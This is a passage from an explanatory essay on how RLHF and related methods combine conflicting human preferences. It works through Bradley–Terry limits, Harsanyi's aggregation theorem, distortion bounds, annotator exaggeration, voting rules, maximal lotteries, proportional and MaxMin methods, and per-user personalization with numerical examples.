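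The noise in people's choices therefore carries some information about how much they care, but not enough. Suppose another five people have $\eta = 1$. Three pick A 80% of the time and two pick it 5% of the time, which gives A exactly half the votes. In the Bradley–Terry model, the three each gain $\log 4$, or about 1.39, from A and the two each lose $\log 19$, or about 2.94, so A lowers total welfare by 1.73. If we swap the names of the two answers, A still gets half the votes but raises total welfare by 1.73. A would also get half the votes if all five were indifferent. Collecting more votes would not distinguish these three groups, since they all produce the same share.

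Halpern and colleagues give the general reason. Let $F$ be the function that turns the gap between a person's utilities into a probability of picking A. The pooled share of votes for A is

$$\bar{P}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F\big(u_i(A) - u_i(B)\big)$$

where $u_i$ is the utility of person $i$. If $F$ were a straight line, this share would depend only on the average gap, and the developer could work out which answer has the higher average utility. But the logistic function is steep near zero and then flattens. Widening a gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of picking A, while widening it from 3 to 4 adds only 3. Strong preferences therefore affect the share less than their size warrants. No other choice model avoids this for gaps of every size, because a straight line eventually passes 100%.

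Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that when there are different types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. In their example, there are three equally common types of reader. One type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another has the reverse values, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but the standard fit narrowly puts the medium summary first, because it gets 50.3% of the votes against either rival. Some people would choose the medium summary anyway, because it is the only length that gives every type of reader something, so it is not obvious that average utility is the right target.

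### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The main argument for that target comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that a system meeting certain conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise the argument, describe how alignment researchers have used it. The conditions are:

- Each person follows expected utility theory, which means that they value a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.
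- The system follows expected utility theory too.
- Everyone has the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is.
- The system respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one gamble to another, so does the system, and if everyone is indifferent, so is the system.

It follows that the system's utility for an outcome $x$ must be

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_i(x)$$

up to an added constant, where $w_i$ is the weight of person $i$. To see why, consider two outcomes that give each person the same utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the system must be too, and its utility can therefore depend only on people's utilities. Now toss a coin to decide between two different outcomes. Each person's utility for the coin toss lies halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes, and the same holds for the system. A function that always takes halfway points to halfway points is linear,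 which leaves only a weighted sum. Unanimous preferences keep the weights from being negative.

The weights are also fixed, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) emphasises. A system that meets the conditions cannot give patients more weight on medical questions and comedians more weight on jokes.

All four conditions are open to doubt. Someone choosing between two careers may prefer neither and still not regard them as equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a single utility function cannot represent such a person. Economists have responded by describing people with several utility functions, an approach that *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) develops further.

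Shared beliefs matter because people can agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow and Ben is 90% sure that it won't. Each would bet £10 on their own forecast and pay a £1 fee, because each expects to gain £7 after the fee. Unanimity requires the system to approve the bet. But whatever probability the system assigns to rain, the bet moves £10 from one of them to the other and costs them £2 in fees. If utility is measured in pounds and both have equal weight, the sum of their utilities falls. Annotators disagree about facts as well as values, so the condition of shared beliefs often fails for preference data.

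The economist Peter Diamond challenged the condition on the system in 1967. If Ana and Ben equally want a single concert ticket and have equal weight, the system ranks giving it to Ana and tossing a coin for it as equally good. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender can reply that fair treatment is good for people and so belongs in their utilities, though that makes the utilities harder to measure.

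Unanimity is the hardest condition to reject. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a system that violates unanimity only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

### Equal weights and a common unit

The theorem allows any positive weights, including a million for Ana and one for Ben. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds impartiality as a separate premise to get equal weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who must choose without knowing which of the affected people they will be. In the opening example, that person has a 60% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 40% chance of losing 0.9, an expected loss of 0.3, and so chooses B. But a more cautious person might care most about avoiding the worst positions, and would then reject equal weights.

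Equal weights also mean little unless people's utilities are measured in a common unit. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by ten, her choices between gambles stay the same, but her influence on an equally weighted sum grows tenfold. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about a later version of the theorem, which can guarantee equal weights only if the scale of each person's utilities is meaningful in itself. In the opening example, A would be the better answer if a unit for the two who lose were worth less than a sixth of a unit for the three who gain.

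A rough comparison can be enough to apply that threshold. A developer who is confident that the units differ by less than a factor of six can choose B without knowing the exact rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are easy, such as weighing one person's inconvenience from wearing a mask against another's severe illness. But they argue that such comparisons need ethical reasons, which utility theory alone cannot provide.

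It is also unclear whether Harsanyi's utilities, which come from choices between gambles, measure how much people care. Suppose Ana would trade a middling answer for a gamble between the best and worst answers only if the chance of getting the best were at least 90%. Her utility for the middling answer is then 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this may be because she likes it almost as much as the best one or because she dislikes risk. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 to treating such numbers as strengths of preference. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves that Harsanyi's utilities and strengths of preference coincide if his theorem and a similar theorem about strength of preference both apply, and concludes that at least one of Harsanyi's conditions must be very demanding.

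Reward models use neither measure. Annotators compare two definite answers, and the Bradley–Terry model estimates strength of preference from how consistently people choose. If the same $\eta$ applies to everyone, an annotator who clicks carelessly seems to care less than a decisive one. The model thus compares people's utilities by a standard that nobody has defended as a measure of welfare.

Shirali and colleagues give a different argument for averaging. Bradley–Terry choices reveal the gaps between a person's utilities but not their level, so adding 5 to all of Ben's utilities changes none of his choices. It also leaves the ranking by average utility unchanged, but it can change who is worst off, and so the ranking by a rule that protects the worst-off person. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums give the same ranking for every set of utilities that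 fits people's choices. This is a good reason not to apply other rules to comparison data alone, but it does not show that averaging is fairer.

### How much welfare a method can lose

If choices cannot show which answer is best, they might still lead to one that is nearly as good. Distortion measures how far short a method can fall:

$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under method } f}$$

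A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible welfare, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the welfare they could have had.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate this for RLHF and for Nash learning, which trains a policy to win at least half the votes against any rival policy. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same $\eta$, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. (They write $\beta$ for $\eta$. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one that sets the strength of the drift penalty.) If people pick the worst possible answer over the best in 1% of comparisons, $\eta$ is $\log 99$, or about 4.6.

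Their results depend on the quantity

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

which compares the slope of the choice curve at zero with its average slope between no preference and the strongest possible one. It therefore measures how much more a unit of weak preference affects the vote than a unit of strong preference. At $\eta = 4.6$ it is about 2.34.

| Method | Distortion without the drift penalty | Distortion with the drift penalty |
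|---|---|---|
| Any rule, one comparison per person | At least $D(\eta)$ | At least $D(\eta)$ |
| Nash learning | $D(\eta)$, or 2.34 at $\eta = 4.6$ | $D(\eta)$ |
| RLHF | More than $D(\eta)$ and at most $D(\eta)^2$, or 5.5 at $\eta = 4.6$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |

For large $\eta$, Nash learning has a distortion of about $\eta/2$, while that of RLHF without the penalty is at least about $\eta$.

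The lower limit for all rules comes from a population in which a minority strongly prefers one answer. Suppose 19% of people give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the rest give A 0 and every other answer 0.1. With $\eta = 4.6$, every pair of answers splits the vote almost equally. A has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but the votes don't distinguish A from the others. If there are many answers, a rule that guesses will almost always miss A. The limit also holds when each person makes several comparisons, if the rule rarely picks an answer that loses every majority vote. A more elaborate rule could look for people who always choose A.

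With the penalty restored, Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF can do much worse. Suppose 96% of people give answers A, B and C utilities of 0.22, 0 and 1, and the other 4% give them 0, 1 and 0. A's average utility is 0.21 and B's is 0.04, and A would win about 70% of votes in a direct comparison. But if C appears in the data a few hundred times as often as A or B, the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on their comparisons with C. B wins 4.9% of votes against C, because the 4% strongly prefer it, while A wins only 4.6%, so B gets a higher score than A.

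Without the penalty this would not matter, because C has the highest score and is also the best answer. But if the starting model gives A and B equally often and C very rarely, the penalty can prevent the policy from learning to give C. Training then moves the policy from A towards B, which gives people about a fifth as much welfare as A. With $\eta = 10$, a similar example can make B 500 times worse than A. At that value, people would pick the worst answer over the best only once in 22,000 choices, making them far more consistent than real annotators seem to be. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion is unbounded for any $\eta$ if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently.

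These examples rely on comparison data that differ greatly from what the starting model produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author with the original paper, finds only moderate losses when the mismatch is smaller. It analyses a version of RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps scores within a fixed range.

The same problem affects leaderboards. Chatbot Arena asks users to choose between answers from two anonymous models and ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues warn that the model at the top could serve users much worse on average than one below it. Because the ranking depends on which pairs the site shows, they are also concerned that new and highly ranked models appear more often.

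Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where the utility scale's zero is, and comparisons contain no information about this. In the opening example, suppose B gives the three people 0 and the two people 0.9, while A gives them 0.1 and 0. B's total is 1.8 and A's is 0.3, a ratio of 6. If everyone had 0.1 more under both answers, the totals would be 2.3 and 0.8, and the ratio would fall to 2.9, although each person's gain or loss from choosing A over B would be the same. The bounds are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how much welfare a particular model loses.

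### What richer questions can reveal

A developer can learn more by asking the same person more than one question. In the group where three people pick A 80% of the time and two pick it 5% of the time, suppose each person compares A and B twice and chooses independently each time. They pick A both times in 38.5% of cases, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. The second comparison therefore shows that the group is divided, but not which side cares more, because the mirror-image group, in which A raises total welfare, also picks A twice in 38.5% of cases. A third comparison distinguishes the two groups, because the original group picks A all three times in 30.7% of cases and the mirror-image group in 34.8%. Real annotators may remember their first choice, so comparisons of different answers are often more useful than repeats.

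Halpern and colleagues describe two recent results of this kind. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and some further conditions hold, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of preference is. The developer can then pursue goals other than the highest average utility. Suppose one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities ranks the first answer higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. With only one comparison per person, no method can determine which answer such a rule should choose.

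Shirali and colleagues use a second label from the same person to improve direct preference optimization. The standard loss treats the pooled share as if everyone had the average gap $\bar{g}$. They add a term for how much people differ:

$$\bar{P}(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(\bar{g}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar{g})\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$$

In the group of five, the average gap is −0.35. The standard approximation predicts that A gets 41% of the votes, and the corrected one predicts 51%, which is much closer to the true 50%. But the corrected formula predicts 49% for the mirror-image group, so it still does not distinguish the two groups. Shirali and colleagues prove that even when every type of user labels every pair, a direct method can find the best policy only by discarding all the pairs on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes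 more resources.

Developers could also ask people to pick the best of three answers. When people choose between red and blue, their votes do not show who would switch to scarlet if it were available. If adding scarlet takes votes only from red, the same people probably like both. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable conditions, choices from three answers reveal almost everything about how people's utilities for different answers vary together.

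Software can record response times without asking annotators anything extra. A quick choice often means one answer seemed clearly better. But annotators may also take longer because the answers are long or they were interrupted, so a developer would have to separate these causes from indecision.

### Exaggeration

The simplest way to learn how much people care is to ask them, but they can exaggerate. Suppose the five people in the opening example report their gains and losses from A on a scale from −1 to 1, and the developer adds up the reports. If the three who gain 0.1 each report 1, the total becomes 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, and A wins. If the other two respond by reporting −1, the total is 1 and A still wins. Once everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the sum gives the same result as a majority vote.

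Rules that protect minorities can be even easier to manipulate. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers annotators who divide 100% between two answers according to how much they favour each. Suppose one annotator's honest split is 60–40 and everyone else's is 20–80. One such rule takes the lowest percentage that anyone gives each answer, here 20 and 40, and rescales them to add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 33–67. If the first annotator reports 87–13 instead, the result is 60–40, which is what that annotator wanted, no matter how many others disagree.

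Park and colleagues propose to charge annotators for the effect of their reports on others. The developer chooses the result $\hat{p}$ with the smallest total distance from everyone's reported opinions, and annotator $i$ pays

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, \hat{p}) - \min_{p} \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p)$$

where $P_j$ is the opinion that annotator $j$ reports and $d$ measures distance. The charge is the extra distance that the annotator's report imposes on everyone else. Honesty is then at least as good for each annotator as any lie, whatever the others report.

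The same principle works in the opening example. If one of the three who prefer A claims a gain of 1.7 instead of 0.1, A wins by 0.1. B would have been better for the other four by a total of 1.6, so the liar pays 1.6 for a gain of 0.1. If everyone is honest, nobody pays. But the charge does not stop people from lying together. If two of the three each claim a gain of 2, A wins and neither pays, because A would still have won if either one of them had not reported.

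Park and colleagues acknowledge that most RLHF projects do not charge annotators, but suggest that governments could do so through taxes, or companies by adjusting pay. Their experiments do not test this scheme, so it is unclear how real annotators would respond. The scheme also assumes that a pound matters equally to everyone. If it matters less to the rich, they can afford to report stronger preferences, so the reports still cannot be compared directly between people.

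Another approach limits the influence of extreme reports. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes Median-of-MLEs, which fits a model to each annotator and combines the models by taking a median. This method leaves annotators little to gain from manipulating their labels. In the opening example, the median of the five honest reports is a gain of 0.1. None of the three people who prefer A can raise it by exaggerating, but the median favours A however much the other two stand to lose.

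## Rules that replace the single average score

Every replacement for the average, including the median, involves a trade-off, and the proposals differ mainly in how they handle disagreement. Some resolve it, either with a voting rule that the developer chooses openly or by favouring whichever group the model serves worst. Others reflect it in what users receive, by varying the answers or training several models. The choice matters more when people disagree more.

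### How much people disagree

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel tips, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers curated three of the answers, two with opposite values and one balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's default answer. Most prompts tested two dimensions that social scientists use to compare values across countries: traditional versus secular, and security versus self-expression.

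In every country, people's average choices spread widely around the balanced answer. The researchers then gave 21 leading models the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place their answers on the same two dimensions. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The comparison concerns broad values, so it doesn't show that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. The main analysis also left out every case where a participant picked the Llama answer, so it gives less weight to people who were happy with a typical model.

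Their other finding affects every rule in this section, because no voting rule can recover a preference for an answer that nobody was offered. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some people would prefer a traditional reply that draws on the user's faith. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers in it.

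Another measure of disagreement is the average share of annotators who side with the majority on a comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for a set of Reddit summaries. However, small panels produce majorities by chance. If annotators chose by coin toss, the average majority would be 75% with three annotators and 69% with four. MultiPref had four annotators per comparison and HelpSteer2 about 3.5, so neither figure shows agreement beyond chance. (MultiPref's is below the coin-toss level, perhaps because of how the researchers counted ties.) The Reddit comparisons had seven or eight annotators each, and coin tosses would give about 65%, so the 84% clearly shows agreement beyond chance. A split at chance level does not prove that people's values conflict, since annotators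 also split when two answers are equally good.

### Choosing the voting rule openly

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose their voting rule deliberately. They illustrate what depends on it with 23 people who rank three answers:

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
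| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda rule gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff, which eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices, removes C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Majority votes form a cycle in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, so B wins. Each answer wins under one of these reasonable rules, and the standard reward model would pick C, as the Borda rule does, even though nobody chose that rule.

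Conitzer and colleagues propose two places for an explicit rule. In the first, several people rank the same answers to a prompt, and the developer combines their rankings before fitting the reward model:

$$R = F(R_1, \dots, R_n)$$

Here $R_j$ is person $j$'s ranking, $F$ is the voting rule, and $R$ is the collective ranking used as training data. Collecting rankings from several people takes more labels per prompt than asking one annotator. The reward model may still not match the collective ranking, because a model with shared parameters can reverse even a unanimous preference.

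In the second, the developer trains a model $\psi$ to predict how a person with features $f_i$ would rate an answer, and combines the predicted ratings afterwards:

$$r(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x, f_1, y), \dots, \psi(x, f_N, y)\big)$$

The features $f_1, \dots, f_N$ describe a sample of people who represent everyone the system affects, including those who never labelled anything. The function $W$ could be an average, a median or a minimum, and the developer could publish it and change it without collecting new data. The developer could also skip the reward, let the simulated people vote on a set of answers each time a user asks something, and return the winner. A rule that picks several winners could return a short list of typical answers.

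In the PluriHarms data, annotators' traits barely predicted their harm ratings, so the members of a simulated panel built from age, education and similar traits would mostly give the average person's ratings. A panel built from each person's earlier choices would probably work better. Conitzer and colleagues offer a research agenda and do not test either design.

### Raising the score of the worst-served group

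One possible choice for $W$ is the minimum. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply it to groups of people and train the policy to solve

$$\max_{\pi} \; \Big( \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \Big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is a reward model for group $u$. The developer does not need to know the groups in advance, only how many there are and which annotator made which choice. The method starts with one reward model per group, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that annotator's choices, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains the policy in small steps, each time raising the score of whichever group currently has the lowest.

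In older experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes and trained a single reward model on their choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, that figure fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained versions of Tulu2-7B, an open model, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. For the smaller group, the version trained on a single reward learned from groups in a ten-to-one ratio won 45% of comparisons, and the MaxMin version won 60%. The paper's headline gain of 33% is the relative increase from 45 to 60. But the MaxMin version learned from groups of equal size, so it is fairer to compare it with the single-reward version that also did. That version won 52% for the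 smaller group, which makes the gain 8 percentage points.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a model trained on a single reward falls short of what would be ideal for a group, and that the shortfall grows as the group's preferences get further from everyone else's. They call this an impossibility result. A MaxMin model is also a single policy, so it can't be ideal for all groups when they want different things, and it only changes which groups bear the shortfall.

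Comparisons reveal only the gaps between a group's scores, so they do not show which group is worst off. Suppose one group scores a warm answer at 2 and a blunt one at 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. Ignoring the drift penalty, the MaxMin policy gives the warm answer a third of the time, which leaves both groups with an average score of 0.67. Adding 1 to both of the second group's scores leaves the gaps unchanged, but the policy then gives the warm answer two thirds of the time. The developer has to choose each group's zero, and that choice determines which group the method protects.

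The minimum group score also ignores group size. A few annotators with extreme preferences can steer the whole model if the clustering puts them in their own group, so the number of groups matters as much as the rule.

### Lotteries that no rival beats on average

Maximal lotteries avoid comparing strength of preference between people, because they use only majority votes. Let $M(y,z)$ be the margin by which people prefer $y$ to $z$. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ such that, for every answer $z$,

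$$\sum_{y} p(y)\, M(y,z) \ge 0$$

In words, an answer drawn from the lottery does at least as well as any fixed rival in an average majority vote.

In the group of 23, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of the three answers. Against A, the lottery loses by 1 when it draws B and wins by 7 when it draws C, so $7c - b$ must not be negative. The three conditions are:

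$$7c - b \ge 0, \qquad a - 3c \ge 0, \qquad 3b - 7a \ge 0$$

The first condition gives $b \le 7c$, the second gives $7c \le \tfrac{7}{3}a$, and the third gives $\tfrac{7}{3}a \le b$. Together they give $b \le 7c \le \tfrac{7}{3}a \le b$, so the three quantities must be equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, A has a probability of 3/11, B of 7/11 and C of 1/11. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. B has the highest probability because the only answer that beats it, A, loses heavily to C.

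Nash learning applies the same idea to whole policies, which makes it usable for language models. It looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to an answer from the rival policy $\pi'$. Developers cannot list every possible answer, so they train the policy against opponents generated from its own earlier versions. In practice they also penalise both sides for drifting from the starting model. When there is one prompt, a finite list of answers and no penalty, the result is exactly the maximal lottery, with the low distortion described earlier.

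Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons of colours. With the five people from the earlier colour example, ordinary RLHF answered red almost every time and the lottery method answered blue, the majority winner. When the researchers removed green, RLHF switched to blue and the lottery method still answered blue. With three people whose rankings formed a symmetric cycle, the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green by chance during training. Both training methods behaved as the theory predicts, but the experiment used no real people's preferences.

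Exact copies of an answer do not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that near-copies can, however close they are. For example, if red and blue tie, a lottery may give each a probability of one half. If a new shade of red is added that ties with red and beats blue by a single vote, blue's probability falls to zero.

A bigger limitation is that the lottery reflects disagreement only when no answer wins a majority against every other answer. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the lottery always picks it, whatever the other 49% prefer.

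### Answers in proportion to their support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each answer to appear about as often as people rank it first. Comparisons do not reveal first choices directly, but they do limit them. Everyone whose first choice is $y$ votes for $y$ in every comparison, so the share of such people cannot be higher than $y$'s worst result. The rule makes each answer's probability proportional to that limit:

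$$u_y = \min_{z \neq y} \bar{P}(y \succ z), \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{u_y}{\sum_z u_z}$$

In the colour example, blue's worst result is 60%, red's is 40%, and green's is zero because everyone prefers red to it. The rule therefore gives blue 60% of the time and red 40%, which are exactly the shares of people who rank them first. In the group of 23 the match is looser:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
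| Share of people who rank it first | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Borda rule | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximal lottery | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| Proportional rule | 28% | 38% | 34% |

Some error is unavoidable because populations with different favourites can produce the same comparison results. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison then splits evenly, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. The rule gives each answer a third of the time in both populations, although B is nobody's favourite in the first. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ answers, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share, or a tenth of that share with 20 answers.

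The researchers tested the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided the probability a rule gives each film by the share of people who rank that film first, then took the lowest ratio, so a perfect score is 1. The proportional rule scored 0.49, while RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0. But people preferred the proportional rule's recommendations to randomly picked films 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning.

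The rule has a setting that moves probability towards the answers whose worst result is best. At its extreme, this setting makes the rule always pick the majority winner if there is one. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with style preferences from GPT-4.1, the purely proportional version scored 0.50 for proportionality, compared with 0.38 for direct preference optimization. Their win rates were almost the same. GPT-4.1 also sorted the answers into groups for the proportionality measurement, which adds noise.

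The lower win rate on films means that users get the answer they prefer less often. If 60% of people want blue and 40% want red, a model that always answers blue gives 60% of users what they want. A model that answers in proportion, without knowing who is asking, does so only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Users who want red then get it 40% of the time instead of never, while users who want blue get it 60% of the time instead of always. Proportionality is easiest to defend where people care about the range of answers across society, such as which authors a model recommends, and harder to defend where each user simply wants a good answer.

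### Several reward models instead of one

Disagreement can also stay in the reward stage. In their 2025 paper, Halpern and colleagues train a small set of reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1, and let the models vote:

$$\hat{P}(y \succ z \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,z)\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if model $j$ scores $y$ above $z$, and as 0 otherwise. The set is pairwise calibrated if these weighted votes match the share of annotators who prefer $y$, for every prompt and pair of answers. Two models are enough for the five people and three colours. One ranks the colours blue, red, green and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them red, green, blue and has a weight of 0.4. Together they exactly match all three shares that the Bradley–Terry scores missed.

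The method needs several labels on each comparison, but no record of who made which choice. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general. But the researchers prove that the number of models needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of annotators. In practice, they fit one reward model to the vote shares, fit the next to the remaining error, readjust the weights, and repeat.

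A developer can then train one policy for each reward model. The system could show users several answers side by side or merge them into one statement. It could also let users pick the policy that suits them, or it could choose one at random according to the weights. For highly contested topics, the researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these.

The experiments used four datasets and sets of up to eight reward models, all built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two to four models were enough to bring the error below that of the best possible single model that always sides with the majority.

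That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. A developer could pair any reward model with its exact opposite, with equal weight on each, and the pair would predict an even split on every comparison. Where 63% of annotators agree, the pair's squared error is about 0.02, against 0.14 for a single model that sides with the majority. The pair beats the benchmark on any dataset where the average majority is below 75%, which includes MultiPref and HelpSteer2, even though one of its models may represent nobody. The results are therefore more convincing on the Reddit summaries, where the average majority is 84%, and on PersonalLLM, where it is 76%, though PersonalLLM's labels come from models' scores instead of people. The researchers also had the reward models in each set rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and found that their rankings differed substantially, though least on Reddit.

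A calibrated set can look reasonable and still contain extreme models, so the researchers also show how to remove the models that disagree most with the population while keeping the set nearly calibrated. This protects users from a model that hardly anyone would endorse, but it could also remove the only model that represents a small minority with unusual views. The votes alone are not enough to tell which has happened.

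### A model for each user

Some researchers would have models learn each user's preferences separately. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an "average user" whom no real person resembles. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the trained model will be direct with everyone. A user in the minority on formality, detail and tone gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Gârbacea accepts that Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to reward models, but takes from it the lesson that no way of combining different preferences is neutral.

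One person provides too few comparisons to train a separate model. A common solution is to share most of the work between users and learn only a few numbers for each of them:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\, r_k(x,y)$$

The components $r_k$ are the same for everyone and might correspond to brevity or warmth, and the weights $w_{i,k}$ describe user $i$. A few choices can then be enough to estimate a new user's weights. Other methods adjust a small part of the language model for each user, or put the user's stated wishes and past conversations into the prompt. Gârbacea expects combinations to work best, using the prompt for the immediate situation and training for lasting preferences.

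As evidence, Gârbacea cites 2024 results showing gains of 15 to 30% over models without personalization on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language tasks. Better scores on this benchmark do not show that users are better off.

Gârbacea also describes personalization as a Pareto improvement, because people with minority tastes gain and nobody loses. This is plausible for style, since a beginner who gets a simpler explanation takes nothing away from an expert. The claim fails when an answer affects someone other than the user, as when a model generates copyrighted stories for those who want them. Conitzer and colleagues compare the general idea to friends who split up to eat at different restaurants, and note that this is not always possible. A government may need one system for all its citizens, and systems with competing goals may conflict.

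Personalization also removes the protection that pooling gives against one annotator's mistakes. One PRISM participant dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. Other annotators can outvote him in a pooled dataset, but a reward model fitted only to his choices would learn to give accurate replies like these low scores. Random errors also cancel out less in one person's data, so an inconsistent annotator would get a model fitted partly to noise.

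The vaccine case illustrates a wider worry, raised in Halpern and colleagues' survey, that personalization may narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already think. The 2025 paper on sets of reward models keeps the sets small partly for this reason. Gârbacea also takes the danger seriously, along with manipulation and the risk that a model fixes people in their current values, but considers it manageable if the same safety limits apply to everyone and models adapt only within them. How far the worry is justified depends on what the model adapts. It can harmlessly adjust the length and tone of a reply about vaccines, but not its claims. Many choices between two replies involve both style and substance, however, so a model that learns from them may adapt both.

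Users will disagree about where to set limits that apply to everyone. Personalization leaves fewer questions that need a collective answer, but the remaining ones, such as what no user may receive, tend to be the most disputed.

### Separate choices as the common input

According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, most of the methods it covers use only the share of people who prefer one answer to another. MaxMin-RLHF also requires a record of which annotator made each choice, and personalization requires a record of each user. This extra information preserves more of the disagreement but still describes individuals one at a time.

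Annotators can explain their choices in writing and still have no influence on one another. In Community Alignment, 44% of the annotations include a written explanation. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model could convert such comments into numerical ratings. Suppose one of the two annotators who chose the blunt reply for the panicking speaker explains that comforting replies will encourage anxious people to depend on the product. Her comment could raise her own rating of the blunt reply, but it could not persuade the three who chose the warm one, because they never see it, and she never hears their reasons. A developer who replaces the Borda rule with a lottery, or one reward model with eight, changes how these five judgements are used, but each annotator still chooses separately between answers that somebody else wrote.

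## Whether a collective interest can be computed from individual choices

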